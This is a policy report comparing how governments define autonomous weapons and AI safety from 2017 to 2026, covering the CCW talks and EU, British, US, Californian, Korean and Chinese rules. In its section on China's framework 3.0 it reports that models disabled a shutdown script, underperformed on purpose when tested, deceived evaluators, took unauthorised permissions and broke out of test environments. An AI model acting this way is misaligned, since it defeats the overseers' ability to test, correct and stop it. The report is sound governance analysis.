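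The drone meets the American definition because, after launch, it finds and attacks targets with no further human input. It does not meet the Chinese definition because the operator can stop it, it attacks only radars, and it does not learn in flight. Without the radio link, the operator could not stop it, but the other two points would still exclude it.

In April 2018 China said that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not on their development. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody can stop and that kill indiscriminately. That may include no weapon that any army would want, since commanders have little use for such a machine and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Under this definition, the ban would have hardly restricted China and would not have covered the Harpys it had bought from Israel.

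The American definition is far broader, but the directive does not ban anything. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A government will want a narrower definition for a ban than for a review, so the two documents' definitions differ partly because they had different purposes.

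### From guiding principles to an agreed description

In November 2019 the CCW's members endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons but did not define the weapons. Under the principles, the law of war continues to apply in full to these and all other weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should review the legality of new weapons, guard against terrorists acquiring them, and avoid anthropomorphising the technology when they make policy. The principles are not binding, and without a definition a government could accept all of them while believing that it owned no autonomous weapons.

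All 128 parties have to agree to any decision under the CCW, so a single government can stop the work without addressing its substance. Varella (2024), in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*, describes how Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure for that November's annual meeting only if the other parties restricted observers. The meeting went ahead informally.

In 2024 the expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator set the target's parameters in advance, or if it only damages objects.

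The description would cover the radar-hunting drone. Several features that China had used to define the weapons appear elsewhere in the text as things to forbid or prevent. States may not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate. They should make sure that they can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission without a human. The features are much more useful as restrictions than as parts of the definition, because a rule that people must be able to stop a weapon has no effect if the definition excludes every weapon that people can stop.

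*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025) covers a September 2025 session at which the chair rewrote the section describing autonomous weapons and delegations disagreed over whether it should include the word "identify". Each extra verb narrows the range of weapons covered. If a weapon must identify, select and engage its target by itself to count as autonomous, a government could argue that a drone is outside the definition because a person had already identified the target.

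The description was among the last things the group settled, in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair put on record that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or its designers' intended purpose. The group had considered narrower proposals based on such criteria and not adopted them. The chair also explained that an exception for a "specific group of targets" applies when the people planning or carrying out an attack have chosen the group themselves, for instance a particular enemy formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system selects which ones to hit, the description covers it.

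The radar-hunting drone therefore counts as an autonomous weapon if its orders are to attack any radar of a certain type, but apparently not if an officer has assigned it the four radars of one particular battery. Directive 3000.09 similarly classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. On this point the UN text is much closer to the American definition than to the Chinese one, and China accepted it.

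The group adopted its report by consensus that night. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had been more concerned about the rules than the definition. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the description in an earlier draft workable but objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people. It also wanted to limit attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it.

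Russia and the United States wanted a narrower text and, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text drops references to the design and development of autonomous weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to the law of war, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole.

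Some of those cuts were based on an argument about definitions. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the same week, the chair acknowledged that some delegations saw certain terms, apparently "predictability" and the other three, as neither agreed language in the law of war nor open to a shared interpretation. The chair added an explanation of what the terms meant in this context, but they were still removed. This suggests that the objectors wanted more than clarity, since they could have asked for a better explanation instead.

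### The votes and the review conference

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities. The votes were 152 to 4 with 11 abstentions in December 2023, 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions in December 2024, and 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions in December 2025.

Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The United States supported the first two but opposed the third, in which the Assembly called on the CCW's members to complete their text "with a view to future negotiations". The change of administration in Washington probably contributed to this shift. None of these votes could start negotiations under the CCW, which still required consensus.

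The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia held up the agenda on the opening day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

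The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said afterwards that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Governments will decide only at the end whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

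A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a binding treaty, as it did for the cybercrime committee that the General Assembly set up in 2019. But that committee was told to elaborate a convention, and it could vote. The weapons group has been told to elaborate "an instrument", which could be almost anything, and any one of the 128 parties can stop it.

### Military interests and the weapons talks

Definitions mattered in the weapons talks. Governments objected to each other's definitions, and the choice between them would decide which weapons a treaty covered. But the definitions don't explain the refusal to negotiate, which continued after everyone had accepted a description.

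At a preparatory meeting the week after the expert group finished, Russia's delegate welcomed the consensus report but said that Russia saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey had gone further on the expert group's last day, saying it was ready to accept the report, including the description, on the understanding that the work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) predicted on the morning the review conference opened, before the dispute over "negotiate" reached its height, that both countries would oppose binding talks.

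Military interests are a better explanation. ABC News described Russia and the United States as wanting a freer hand to develop these weapons. Jurist reported that at the conference Russia cited one of its own earlier papers, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia's objections have also changed. In 2017 it complained that nobody could point to working examples of such weapons. By 2026, when weapons makers and armies had working examples, it argued that existing law was enough and objected to the word "negotiate".

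Russia and the United States both argue, perhaps sincerely, that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and Russia adds that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Supporters of a treaty reply that the law's drafters did not have machines that choose targets in mind. The two sides disagree about whether new rules are necessary, and they would still disagree if every government used the same definition.

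Definitions could still matter in later talks. The agreed description is provisional, and Turkey stressed that it did not bind anyone's future position. Governments may have accepted it because it has no consequences yet, just as the Pentagon can accept a broad definition that leads only to a review. If negotiators attach a ban to the same words in 2028, some governments will probably want to change them to avoid giving up weapons.

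## How the European Union, Britain, the United States and Korea defined safety, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026 the EU, California and Korea attached legal duties to their definitions of dangerous AI, so the wording began to cost companies money. Britain and the US federal government relied on testing institutes and voluntary agreements, and both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. These governments want to prevent some of the same disasters, but they disagree, mostly about what else counts as a safety problem and which models to examine.

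### The EU: product safety plus rights

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, borrows its method from EU rules on lifts, toys and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer checks its product against legal requirements, brings in an outside inspector if the product is risky enough, attaches a CE mark and can then sell it in every member state. The Act applies this method to software for a wider purpose, which Article 1 defines as ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

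Under the EU's AI Act, a system can count as high-risk because it might injure people or violate their rights. A tool that reads X-rays is usually high-risk because it is a medical device. Software that ranks job applicants is unlikely to injure anybody, but is high-risk because employment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, along with education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. The makers of both must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity. An outside body inspects the X-ray tool. The maker of the recruitment software can generally do its own check, although discrimination is probably harder to measure than a misread X-ray.

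The EU's AI Act uses "safety" in a fairly narrow sense, close to protection from physical harm, and treats rights as a separate interest. It also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the main concern of American policy.

The EU AI Act gives safety a much wider meaning in its rules on systemic risk from the most capable general-purpose models. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities" and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on them. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

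The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, so the Act adds a fixed threshold and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

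A developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet these duties, and its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that follow the chapter must always examine four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
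- loss of control, including cases where a model deceives people or resists changes to its goals
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk, the company tests the model, compares the result with limits it set in advance, and decides whether to go ahead. It then sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Because each company sets its own limits, two companies can both follow the chapter and accept different levels of risk.

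The chapter uses "safety" for measures that stop a model from causing harm, even if a criminal is using it, and "security" for measures that stop people from stealing the model or tampering with it. The EU therefore classifies misuse as a safety problem, while Britain now classifies it as a security problem.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

Most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as recruitment software and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

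In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, EU legislators explained that they had delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards for proving compliance and the national supervisory bodies were late. They insisted that they were not lowering the level of protection, but a delay does lower it temporarily, and for some systems that could last a long time. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until somebody substantially modifies it. Recruitment software that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore escape the high-risk rules for years if its design isn't substantially changed and public authorities don't use it. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

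The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The EU is therefore supervising frontier models for dangers before most of its rules on biased recruitment software or AI in medical devices take effect, even though the Act began as a law about products and rights.

The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a "safety component" of a product, a status that can make an AI system high-risk. A component has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies on that ground. In a lift, for example, a program that stops the doors closing on a passenger would qualify, but one that shortens waiting times generally would not. Orrick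 adds that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because its maker has not installed reasonable safeguards. A company that wants to keep an image generator on the market therefore needs evidence that its filters work against users who try to get round them. The preamble justifies the ban by the risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and mentions dignity and private life.

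### Britain: from safety to security

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a definition of safety about as broad as any government has published. Its founding document defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating deliberate or accidental harms from AI, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted the institute to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported when his successors renamed it.

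Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

The government took bias and freedom of speech out of the remit, stating that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (quoted in GovInsider, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*). Kyle nevertheless told Parliament that the new name described the priorities the institute had always had, and that his department handled bias elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge competition (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

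That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, or with the institute's early publications, which discussed biased output. But bias had never been its main work, so dropping the subject did not require the institute to close a large programme. It kept its tests for dangerous capabilities and gained a team to study criminal misuse.

The institute also kept loss of control within its scope. Its research agenda, published in May 2025, included autonomous systems, and in July it announced a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The agenda even kept some social questions, such as how AI influences people's beliefs. The institute therefore still has more in common with the EU's code than its new name suggests.

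Britain and the EU classify the harm of child sexual abuse material differently. Britain lists it as a crime with security implications, while the EU bans AI systems that generate it, partly to protect children's fundamental rights.

Britain has no law requiring developers to give the AI Security Institute anything. Companies let the institute test their models under voluntary agreements, so its definition of AI security determines what its staff look for but not when a company may release a model.

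### The United States: from "safe, secure, and trustworthy" to Super Intelligence

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 set out eight guiding principles. The first was that AI "must be safe and secure" (GovInfo), which would require reliable and standardised evaluations. The others covered matters such as workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

The order's main legal duty was much narrower. Companies had to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", including the results of their safety tests. These were broadly trained models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Until officials wrote a more detailed standard, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶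 operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's distinction between the definition people publish and the one they use, because its idea of trustworthy AI covered discrimination, but developers did not have to report a model on that ground.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. He also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

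The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the government's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also took on assessing foreign models and defending American companies against foreign rules that the US government considers burdensome. The international network of such institutes has since dropped "safety" from its name too.

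In July 2025 the administration told NIST to remove misinformation from its framework for managing AI risks, but it still worried about some content. Two months later the renamed centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found, among other things, that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than American models did. This was a test for misinformation, although the centre treated it as a foreign influence issue.

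Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the clearest statement of what the federal government now wants to prevent. It does not contain the word "safety" and is mainly about defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities from hackers, and protecting American technology from theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

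The order creates a category called "covered frontier models". Agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations and decide what level of ability qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models reach that level. A developer may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before sale, but that the final text rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence.

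Measuring what a model can do is a more direct test of danger than counting training operations. But it is a poor basis for cooperation if the tests and the threshold are secret, because a foreign regulator cannot tell whether its own test would give the same result. A model that is mediocre at hacking but good at biology could also fall outside the category, although the standards centre might still examine it.

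Trump's order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), renamed AI "Super Intelligence" but changed none of this. It uses the existing definition of AI in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. Agencies may not even "acknowledge" the old name "in any applicable setting", as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The order sets no date for the switch and does not change older documents, so Executive Order 14409 still refers to artificial intelligence.

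Agencies have complied unevenly. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme for AI supply chains, uses both names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use "SI" only for models that have reached or nearly reached superintelligence. That would limit the term to a few frontier models at most.

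*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Wiley, warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. The difference would matter most if Congress changed what the term covers as well as the name. If the new definition covered only highly capable systems, some federal laws might no longer apply to ordinary AI.

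### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and has one of the most exact definitions of AI danger in any law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

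1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information a model provides if that information was already publicly available in much the same form, such as in a published chemistry textbook.

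California's definition is so exact that it leaves a lot out. A medical chatbot whose bad advice killed 60 patients over a year would fall outside it, because the deaths did not come from one incident and the model did none of the three things the definition lists. A hacker who directs a model step by step also seems to fall outside it, because the law addresses cyberattacks that a model carries out without human supervision. Executive Order 14409 also lists cyberattacks, but it is meant to stop anyone who attacks with a model's help, including that hacker.

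California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The state does not test the models or approve their release, so its evidence comes mainly from company disclosures, along with incident reports and employee whistleblowers, whom the law protects.

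In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against the growing number of differing state AI laws. JD Supra notes that a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order and would normally need an act of Congress or a valid agency rule.

### Korea's two lists, and Japan

South Korea is unusual in defining AI safety in law, which the AI Act and SB 53 do not do. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, describes safety as a condition that protects people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI and maintains the basis for trust in a society that uses it. Including trust makes the definition broader than physical safety, though the law does not explain how to measure trust.

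Korea's strictest safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Article 32 requires their operators to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Unlike the EU's code, the article does not name weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

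The law has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, which it defines by use. The areas include health care, energy, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren, and the government can add others that significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights, according to CSET's English translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. Operators need plans for managing risks and protecting users, a way for humans to intervene, and records of what they have done, according to Cooley (2026). They must also make an effort to assess the effect on fundamental rights. A large model that a hospital uses for diagnosis could fall under both sets of rules.

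Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials called their duties for frontier models a world first. Korea was first only among individual countries, because the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's since 1 January 2026. Korea's penalties are light. A company that ignores an order to comply risks a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

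It is unclear how many models the Korean threshold covered at first. In September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that no model in Korea or abroad met it, but by then the research group Epoch AI had estimated that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had used about five times the threshold amount of computing. Outsiders can only estimate these figures unless a developer publishes them. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed, but the law counts the total number of operations used in training.

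Japan chose a lighter law, the AI Promotion Act of May 2025, which sets no compute threshold and has no penalties. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then offer guidance. Japan has kept the name of its AI Safety Institute, so one can infer little from an institute's name about how strictly its government regulates.

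### One model under three thresholds

Suppose a company trains a language model with 420 billion parameters, another name for weights, on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the two figures together and then by six:

6 × (4.2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

| Law | Threshold | Model's compute relative to it | Result |
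|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | 5 times | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Half | Not a frontier model |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | Half | Not high-performance AI |

In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model for systemic risks and protect it from theft. California and Korea impose none of the corresponding duties on it for the same model. The example is realistic, since Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024.

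If the company then uses another 6 × 10²⁵ operations for further training, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model exceeds all three thresholds. SB 53 explicitly counts this later training. Coverage under American federal policy depends on the model's score on the classified cyber tests, not on the amount of computation.

The different results do not come from different views about which harms matter. A gap between thresholds is also the easiest disagreement to settle, because governments need only change a number. The most capable models of 2026 have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, so the gap mainly affects older and cheaper models. Those could still be dangerous, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing.

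### The definitions compared

The table compares the main definition or programme in each place. It leaves out general laws on crime, privacy and discrimination, which also apply to AI.

| | Harms | Protected interests | Systems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act and code) | Injury, rights violations, weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Health, safety, fundamental rights, society | Products, sensitive uses, and general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | Conformity checks; model evaluations and reports to the AI Office |
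| Britain (AI Security Institute) | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control | National security and the public | Mainly frontier models | Government tests that companies agree to |
| United States (Order 14409) | Cyberattacks and theft of technology | Government networks, infrastructure, American companies | Models that reach a classified level of cyber ability | Classified tests; voluntary access |
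| California (SB 53) | Three kinds of event with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Life, health and property | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Published plans and reports; incident reports |
| Korea (AI Basic Act) | Risks to life, body, property, rights and trust | Citizens and users | Models at or above 10²⁶ operations; high-impact uses | Risk management results sent to the ministry; operators' records |

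## What China means by AI safety, 2023 to 2026

China's binding AI rules mostly concern the content that chatbots and similar services produce for the public. Its policy documents cover much more, and since 2024 they have warned of AI systems escaping human control, a danger that the EU's code and California's SB 53 also cover. China's rules and policy documents are both about *anquan* (安全), the Chinese word for safety and security, and analysts disagree about which better reflect what the government means by it.

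### One word, two translations

Translators of Chinese AI documents have to choose between "safety" and "security" for the word 安全. China's main policy document on AI risks is the 人工智能安全治理框架. Its publisher, a national standards committee on cybersecurity known as TC260, calls it the "AI Safety Governance Framework" in English, but CADE's news item *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* uses "security". In *AI Safety in China #20*, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, uses both words to translate 安全、可靠、可控, the official slogan for what the technology should be: "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable".

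Some translators render *anquan* as both "security" and "safety" within a single text. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) uses "security barrier" in the title of an essay by China's minister of state security, but "safe" in a list of goals for AI that benefits all humanity. The full Chinese title of China's standard for testing chatbots, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC, 2025), contains *anquan* twice, and the English version translates one as "Cybersecurity" and the other as "Safety".

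The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An AI *anquan* incident can therefore be an accident, which English readers would associate with "AI safety", or an attack, which they would associate with "AI security". It can also be a chatbot spreading a political rumour, because Chinese officials also speak of political and ideological *anquan*. A government invited to talks may send standards experts if the invitation says "AI safety" and intelligence officers if it says "AI security".

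Chinese has more exact compound terms. Engineers distinguish functional safety (*gongneng anquan*), which concerns malfunctions, from information security (*xinxi anquan*), which concerns attacks. However, China gave the second term a much wider political meaning at the UN. A bilingual agreement could define compounds like these or list the events it covers.

### The 2023 rules and the chatbot test

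The main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They came after rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media such as deepfakes. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the origins of those earlier rules.

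Providers must uphold "core socialist values". Their services may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The measures also forbid terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Other clauses, which resemble EU rules, require providers to take steps against discrimination, respect privacy and intellectual property, and try to make answers more accurate. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm.

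The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company that develops a model and keeps it in the laboratory. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about loss of control, because a model could deceive its testers or break out of a test environment long before the company sells access to it.

TC260 published detailed requirements for the assessment in February 2024, and a revised version took effect as a national standard on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but in practice a model must pass the CAC's standards before it can legally launch in China, according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. Colville reports that the standard lists 31 main risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which companies must update monthly.

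The February 2024 version sorted its 31 risks into five groups: eight violations of core socialist values, nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial offences, seven violations of other people's rights, and two kinds of inaccurate or useless answer. It set these minimum samples and pass marks:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
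| Training data, reviewed by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last check prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse every political question. Some questions the model should answer are about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so its developer has to teach it acceptable answers as well as forbidden subjects.

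A pass mark for the average score suits some harms much better than others. Suppose a question bank has 2,000 questions, and only 20 concern one risk. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and a model that failed all ten would lose one percentage point. That may be tolerable for breaches of business ethics, but not for help with biological weapons, where one useful answer to the wrong person could be enough to cause serious harm.

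Neither biological weapons nor loss of control is on the list of 31 risks. The February 2024 requirements mentioned both in a general paragraph but included no tests for them. Providers were told to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making biological or chemical weapons.

### Loss of control in the three frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has updated every September since 2024, covers these dangers in more detail. The first version was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, an October 2023 Chinese government statement that called for AI to remain under human control.

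TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) listed loss of control last among its ethical risks, under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It described the risk of AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and trying to seize control from humans. Its technical remedies for ethical risks were filters against discrimination and emergency controls for systems in key sectors, neither of which specifically addressed AI that seeks power.

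The same document gave more practical attention to weapons. It warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it told developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of training and to get better at tracing how customers use their systems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* said this first version gave frontier risks "substantial treatment". That is a fair description of the dangers it lists, but it is too generous about the remedies for loss of control.

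Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It also introduced principles for grading risks (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*) and called for more consensus on addressing loss of control together (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). Its contributors included leading laboratories and universities, as well as Alibaba and Huawei (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

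Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap", according to the state newspaper China Daily. In a commentary published on the CAC's website, Wang wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. His list includes both political stability and human survival, which Western analysts often treat as rival interpretations of Chinese policy.

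TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, is more urgent than the 2024 version. Its preface says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. The 2024 version promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 version adds threats to human survival and development.

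The 2026 text now also lists unwanted autonomous behaviour among the flaws of models themselves. It describes models that take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports of one model that disabled a shutdown script to continue its task, and of others that deliberately performed worse after noticing they were being tested. It adds that models have broken out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. Two years earlier, TC260 had described such behaviour as a future possibility.

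The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is broader than its English equivalent in AI safety debates. The 2024 framework also used it for failures of systems such as self-driving cars and diagnostic software after improper use or an outside attack. The 2026 version applies it to a single warehouse robot or a fleet of vehicles, where one failure can spread. Because the term covers both an out-of-control warehouse robot and an AI that seizes power, a promise to cooperate on *shikong* would need to specify which it means.

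At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and version 3.0 repeats this list in its principle on loss of control. That principle therefore has political weight, though it creates no legal duty.

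Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the framework is guidance rather than compulsory law, in an interview reproduced by 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Wen added that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, and that a company that follows it may gain its customers' trust.

Officials also admit the testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said regular specialist tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards still had to catch up (quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

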